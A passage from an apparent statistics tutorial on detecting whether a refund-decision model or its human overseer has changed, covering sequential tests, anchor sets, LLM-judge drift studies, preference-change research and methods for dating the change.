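A new random sample doesn't have this problem. The retailer can run the one-off SPRT on it, which takes 77 to 94 answers on average, or about two days if she answers 50 a day. With one real change a year and a false alarm every 500 days, as in an earlier example, about 58% of alarms are real if we ignore the other reasons. If the SPRT has 5% error rates, a "stale" verdict raises that probability to 96%, and a "sound" verdict lowers it to 7%.

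The sample should cover several days, because 100 answers from one bad day would only show that she had a bad day. If a lapse lasts a whole month, like the overworked December mentioned earlier, the retailer has to repeat the check in January or ask her.

### Checking the model and the cases

To check the model, the retailer needs a log of old cases with the model's exact inputs and predictions. A deterministic model should reproduce every prediction. If the model involves chance, the retailer should know beforehand how often its predictions vary from run to run. The retailer can also rerun the cases from the customers' original requests. If the stored inputs give the old predictions but the original requests do not, the fault lies in the software that turns requests into inputs. For example, a field that used to contain "opened" may now arrive blank.

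A harder mix of requests can also raise the disagreement rate. With the rates used earlier, 20% for borderline requests and 5% for clear-cut ones, doubling the share of borderline requests to 40% would raise the overall rate from 8% to 11%. It would reach 16% only if 73% of requests were borderline. The retailer can check whether the mix explains the increase by weighting the new answers to match the old mix. If the weighted rate is still well above 8%, the mix is not the whole explanation.

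In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure. A language model graded shop-chatbot conversations from 1 to 5, and another procedure kept rewriting the grader's instructions to match human scores. After 214 conversation turns, they abruptly changed the distribution of human scores, without changing how the humans had scored any given turn. One grader's median error rose from 0.38 to 0.67 points, slightly higher than with its original instructions. Later rewrites restored its advantage over those instructions. The rewritten instructions may have fitted the earlier cases too closely, although the experiment does not establish that. After such a change, the retailer should add answers about the new kind of request and keep the old answers, which still reflect her standards.

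The question she is asked may also have changed, or may never have been clear. Luo and Gao explain that at Meta, a disagreement between a reviewer and the automated judge can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or an improved judge. When accuracy falls below its limit, staff investigate the reviewers as well as the judge. After two such investigations, the share of target cases found rose from 58% to 80% on one product and from 24% to 81% on another. There was no control group, but these recoveries suggest that the human reviews are often worth checking too.

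### Separating a changed judge from a changed product

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies a closely related problem. Many companies use a language-model judge to score the output of their AI products. If the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or an unannounced update may have made the judge stricter. Li distinguishes these two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people scored before monitoring began.

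Two betting tests run side by side. The main test monitors the product. A cheap model scores every item, the expensive judge scores a random 30%, and the test bets that quality has fallen in some category. The anchor test monitors the judge. After every five items from the product, the current judge rescores one of 200 human-scored anchors. The test subtracts the human score from the judge's score and bets that the average gap has moved from its starting value. For each quality being rated, it places one bet that the judge has become more lenient and another that it has become harsher. Five qualities make ten bets, so to keep the chance of a false alarm to 10%, the test raises an alarm only when one of the bets has turned $1 into $100.

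The product cannot affect the anchors, because neither the items nor their human scores ever change. Only the judge can move the gap. A changed judge can trigger both tests, however, since it also scores the product. Li's rule therefore allows the anchor test some extra time, a guard window of W items:

- If neither test raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test or within W items after it, the judge has changed.
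- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not follow within W items, the product has changed.

When only the product changes, the chance of wrongly attributing the alarm to the judge is at most 10% for any W. When only the judge changes, the rule wrongly attributes the alarm to the product if the main test raises its alarm more than W items before the anchor test does. More frequent anchors and a larger W both make this error less likely, but a larger W also delays the conclusion that the product has changed.

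Li tested the method on scores for chatbot responses and for text summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after 300. The first change replaced the judge, one version of Google's Gemini, with another version, which moved the average scores by at most 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. The rule identified a changed judge in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed the change to the product. The median detection took about 500 items. Another comparison in the paper reports a 97% detection rate on the chatbot data, which suggests that two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

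The absence of wrong verdicts is only weak evidence that the rule works. The new version was slightly more lenient, and the main test reacts only to falling scores, so it was unlikely to raise an alarm. A second experiment tested the rule harder. Li told the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure. This made the main test more likely to raise an alarm that could be wrongly attributed to the product. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule gave the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot data, compared with 91 with a window of 50. It was correct in every run on the summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more and so set off the anchor test sooner.

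Half of those 120 runs also included a real decline in the product, and Li counts "the judge has changed" as the correct verdict for them too. The rule is designed to give that verdict because scores from a changed judge are no longer good evidence about the product. But a company that stopped investigating at that verdict would miss the decline.

The number of anchors matters a great deal. In one set of 60 runs, the judge's scores were artificially lowered and nothing else changed. With a guard window of 50 items and only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of those runs. It never made this mistake on the same data with 200 anchors, scored once every five items.

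Li also ran a rolling-window z-test, a common industry method, on the anchor scores, repeating it after every new score. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged chatbot and 67% of the unchanged summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the betting test. A classical detector with a calibrated threshold kept false alarms to 8% on the chatbot data but detected the new Gemini version in only 8% of runs.

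The method costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. It pools all the anchors, so it could miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic. The test of the product is also much weaker than the test of the judge, and detected a decline in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot data. Li assumes that the human scores remain a valid standard, and recommends having people rescore the anchors from time to time.

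### When the human may be the one who moved

That assumption fails in the refund system, where the overseer may have changed while the model stayed the same. If the retailer copied Li's test, it would compare the model's current predictions with the overseer's recorded answers. A stale model still matches those answers as well as it ever did, so the test would find nothing, and the overseer has to answer the anchors again herself.

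The retailer can use one anchor set for both checks. Rerunning the anchors through the model shows whether the model has changed, and asking the overseer about them again shows whether her answers have changed. A change in the mix of requests affects neither result. As with Li's guard window, the retailer should wait, in this case until both results are in, before deciding the cause.

Anchors work best when they come from the category under suspicion. If her new strictness affects only opened goods, we calculate that about 46% of her answers about opened goods would differ from those on record, compared with the usual 10%. If she answers 20 of these anchors again, the retailer should expect about nine reversals instead of two. If nothing had changed, the chance of nine or more reversals would be less than 1 in 10,000.

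Another 20 anchors from other categories serve as a control. If she reverses about two of those, the change is confined to opened goods. If reversals are common in every category and go in both directions, she is probably tired or hurried. Reversals that nearly all go from "refund" to "refuse" are better evidence of a stricter standard.

Anchors chosen at random would be much less useful. Her usual answer has changed on only about 9% of all requests, so the share of reversals would rise from 10% to about 17%. Each random anchor would give the retailer less evidence than a fresh case does, so the anchors are better for explaining alarms than for raising them.

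Anchors can reveal a change that the disagreement rate doesn't show. If the overseer gradually adopts the model's view of late returns, which was wrong by her old standards, she disagrees with the model less often and CUSUM never raises an alarm. Only her reversals on old cases show that her standards have changed. This is a reason to re-ask a few anchors each month even without an alarm.

### How much two reversals prove

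Suppose she used to refund a certain kind of request without exception, and the retailer puts one to her again on two separate occasions. Both times she refuses it. Assume that she departs from her usual answer 5% of the time, close to the noise floor estimated earlier, and that each departure is independent. If her standards are unchanged, both refusals were slips. If she now usually refuses such requests, both were normal answers. The evidence for a real change is

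(0.95 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 361 to 1.

One refusal would have given 19 to 1.

The figure of 361 holds only if we are certain what her usual answer used to be. If the record contains a single "refund", that answer may have been the slip. We calculate that two later refusals then favor a change by only 18 to 1, if we have no other information about which answer she preferred. Two old answers that agree raise this to about 180 to 1. The anchor set should therefore include cases that she has answered twice the same way.

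The probability of a change depends on the prior odds as well as the ratio. If 58% of alarms are real, and a real change affects 9% of requests, the chance that her usual answer to a random request has changed is about 5%. Two reversals move the odds from roughly 18 to 1 against a change to 20 to 1 in favor. If the retailer re-asks 100 unchanged cases twice each, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show two reversals by accident. The retailer should therefore count reversals across the anchor set rather than rely on a single case.

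The calculation's weakest assumption is that slips are independent, because the overseer may remember her earlier answers. To be consistent, she may repeat her recent refusal. If she does that half the time, the ratio falls from 361 to about 35. She may also stick to her old approval, which hides a real change.

Fatigue raises the overseer's error rate and can affect both her original answer and her repeat answer. If she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time when tired, and is tired on both occasions, the likelihood ratio favoring a real change over two errors is 16 to 1. Asking on different days, early in each session, makes it less likely that she is tired both times.

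Hard cases have a similar effect. With the earlier floor of 18.4% for borderline requests, two reversals favor a change by about 20 to 1. With the 2.6% floor for clear-cut requests, they favor it by about 1,400 to 1. Pooling the two kinds of request can overstate the evidence for a change. Suppose the overseer answers 10% of requests by mental coin toss and always answers the rest consistently. Her average error rate is still 5%, but 2.5% of unchanged cases now produce two reversals, ten times as many as independent slips would, so two reversals favor a change by only 37 to 1.

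### Different ways of changing one's mind

A well-established change in answers can still have several explanations. Keswani and colleagues analyzed data from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 6–20% rate of changed answers reported earlier comes from six comparisons that appeared twice in every session. Participants were less consistent when they found a comparison difficult or weighed more factors.

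The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers from each session, and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sampling error would make models fitted to 60 answers disagree even if the participant's preferences had not changed, but it would not by itself explain a decline with time.

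Dividing participants at the median on both kinds of stability gave four groups, which seemed to change in different ways:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models across sessions | People | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on the factors that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Much the same, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many factors in much the same way |
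| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many factors, but shifted their importance |

Personal prediction models made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. In three of four tests, errors for the last group also increased with the number of questions since training.

These changes can be hard to interpret. In the first pattern, people who come to rely on one or two factors may be tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what matters to them. The retailer would want its model to learn the change only in the second case. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell the two apart from choices alone and also need to collect people's reasons. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over several days, so a manager making real ones over several years may change in other ways.

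The retailer can similarly compare her answers from before and after the change. If the only difference is that opened goods now count against a refund, the change looks like a policy. If she has also stopped taking account of the customer's history, she may have stopped reading it. Planted cases and the time she spends on each request would help the retailer tell which explanation is right.

### Whether she endorses the change

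None of these tests can show that she stands by her new answers. She may be applying a policy she has thought about, or reacting to one customer who cheated her. If she would refuse the same requests in either case, more answers of the same kind will not show which explanation is right.

The retailer should show her some of the reversed cases, with her old and new answers side by side, and ask which she wants the system to follow. She might choose the new answers, return to the old ones, or decide that the difference depends on something the screen did not show. This conversation should come after the blind re-asking, since it would influence any later answers. Her explanation is limited evidence, because people can give sincere reasons for choices that had other causes.

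The system itself may have influenced her. A sampling rule that sends her mostly suspicious claims about opened goods could convince her that claims about opened goods are usually dishonest. Her answers would show a real and lasting change, which she might endorse even though she formed her view of the customers from a biased sample. If she sees the model's predictions, anchoring on them could have a similar effect.

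Detecting influence requires a comparison. If several managers make these decisions, the retailer can randomly choose which managers see predictions, or which receive the suspicious claims, and check whether their answers diverge. With only one overseer, it can vary what she sees from week to week, but one week's effect may carry over into the next. The retailer should at least log everything the system showed her before each answer. It could then tell her that most of the claims she saw were chosen because they were suspicious, and ask whether she would still set the same policy.

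### Dating the change

To decide which past predictions to review, the retailer needs to know when the change happened. CUSUM provides an estimate with no extra work. Its evidence stays near zero while the model is sound and climbs after a change, so the last time it was at zero is roughly when the climb began. In the ten-day example, the evidence was last at zero on day 4 and the alarm came on day 10. CUSUM therefore correctly estimates that she changed after day 4.

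Emura and Ho (2016) attribute this estimate to Page, the inventor of CUSUM. For yes-or-no data, they give maximum likelihood as the alternative, which picks the date that makes the observed answers most probable. If the disagreement rates before and after the change are the ones CUSUM was designed for, the two methods pick the same date. They can differ if the retailer also estimates the new rate from the data.

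The last zero can come after the true change if a few agreements soon after the change return the evidence to zero, or before it if the evidence was already climbing by chance. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, derives a formula for the average error, assuming that the change comes long after monitoring began and that the alarm threshold is high. For the refund system, we estimate that the last zero misses the true date by about 45 answers on average, or a little over two days, and is late somewhat more often than early.

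A range of dates is safer than a single estimate. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct such a range for any detector. They prove that no method can produce a range guaranteed to include the true date 95% of the time if the detector has a finite average run length. Such a detector sometimes raises an alarm before any change has happened, and then no past date is correct. Their guarantee therefore applies only when the alarm comes after a real change.

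The method tests each possible date of the change and rejects it if the answers just before it already look changed or the answers just after it still look unchanged. Rejecting a date requires a likelihood ratio of 2/(α × r), where α is the permitted error and r is the chance that the detector would have raised no alarm before that date if nothing had changed. With a 5% error, a run length of 500 days and a change around day 200, r is about 67% and the required ratio is about 60. We estimate that the range of remaining dates would usually start about a week before the true change and end a day or two before the alarm.

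This version requires knowing the disagreement rate before the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes that requirement by comparing the ranks of scores, as the conformal tests described earlier do. If the overseer changed later than the date being tested, the answers after that date mix her old and new standards, and the ranks become uneven. The method assumes that the order of the answers carries no information within either period, before or after the change. A gradual change or a run of bad days violates this assumption.

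### Reviewing past decisions and asking directly again

Saha and Ramdas point out that the two ends of the range have different uses. The retailer can treat answers from before the earliest plausible date as unaffected and skip reviewing them, and it can safely retrain on answers from after the latest plausible date. In the refund example, only a day or two of answers fall between the latest plausible date and the alarm, so most of the new training data will have to come from the confirmation sample and later questions.

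If the alarm comes a week after the change, the earliest plausible date for the change is about two weeks before the alarm. The system has made 14,000 decisions since that date, about 2,800 of them on opened goods. A retrained model can pick out the ones it would now decide differently, and she can review those first. Roughly 560 of the 2,800 should be mismatches caused by the change, all from the week after it. The retailer should not apply the new standard to decisions made before the change, because they were right by the standard she held at the time.

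The date also helps to identify the cause. If the range includes a model update, a new supplier or a memo about opened goods, the retailer should investigate that first. But if the company updates its software every Tuesday, any two-week range will include an update, so its timing is weak evidence that it caused the change. If the range contains no update since the last sound audit, that is better evidence that the model did not cause the change.

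The retailer should start asking her directly as soon as the alarm comes, without waiting for the diagnosis. It can limit this to the suspected category. If that is opened cosmetics, she would get about 50 requests a day, which she could answer herself. If it is all opened goods, she would get 200, twice what she can manage, so the retailer would have to send her the expensive ones and delay others or accept some errors. Her answers will correct decisions and provide training data, but the test of the overall disagreement rate still needs its own random sample.

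If the checks suggest chance or a passing lapse, the retailer can restart CUSUM at zero and go back to using the model's predictions. If they suggest new standards that she endorses, the retailer should keep asking her until a retrained model passes an audit that starts from the assumption that it is stale. She should also answer the affected anchors again, so that the next comparison uses her current standards as the baseline.
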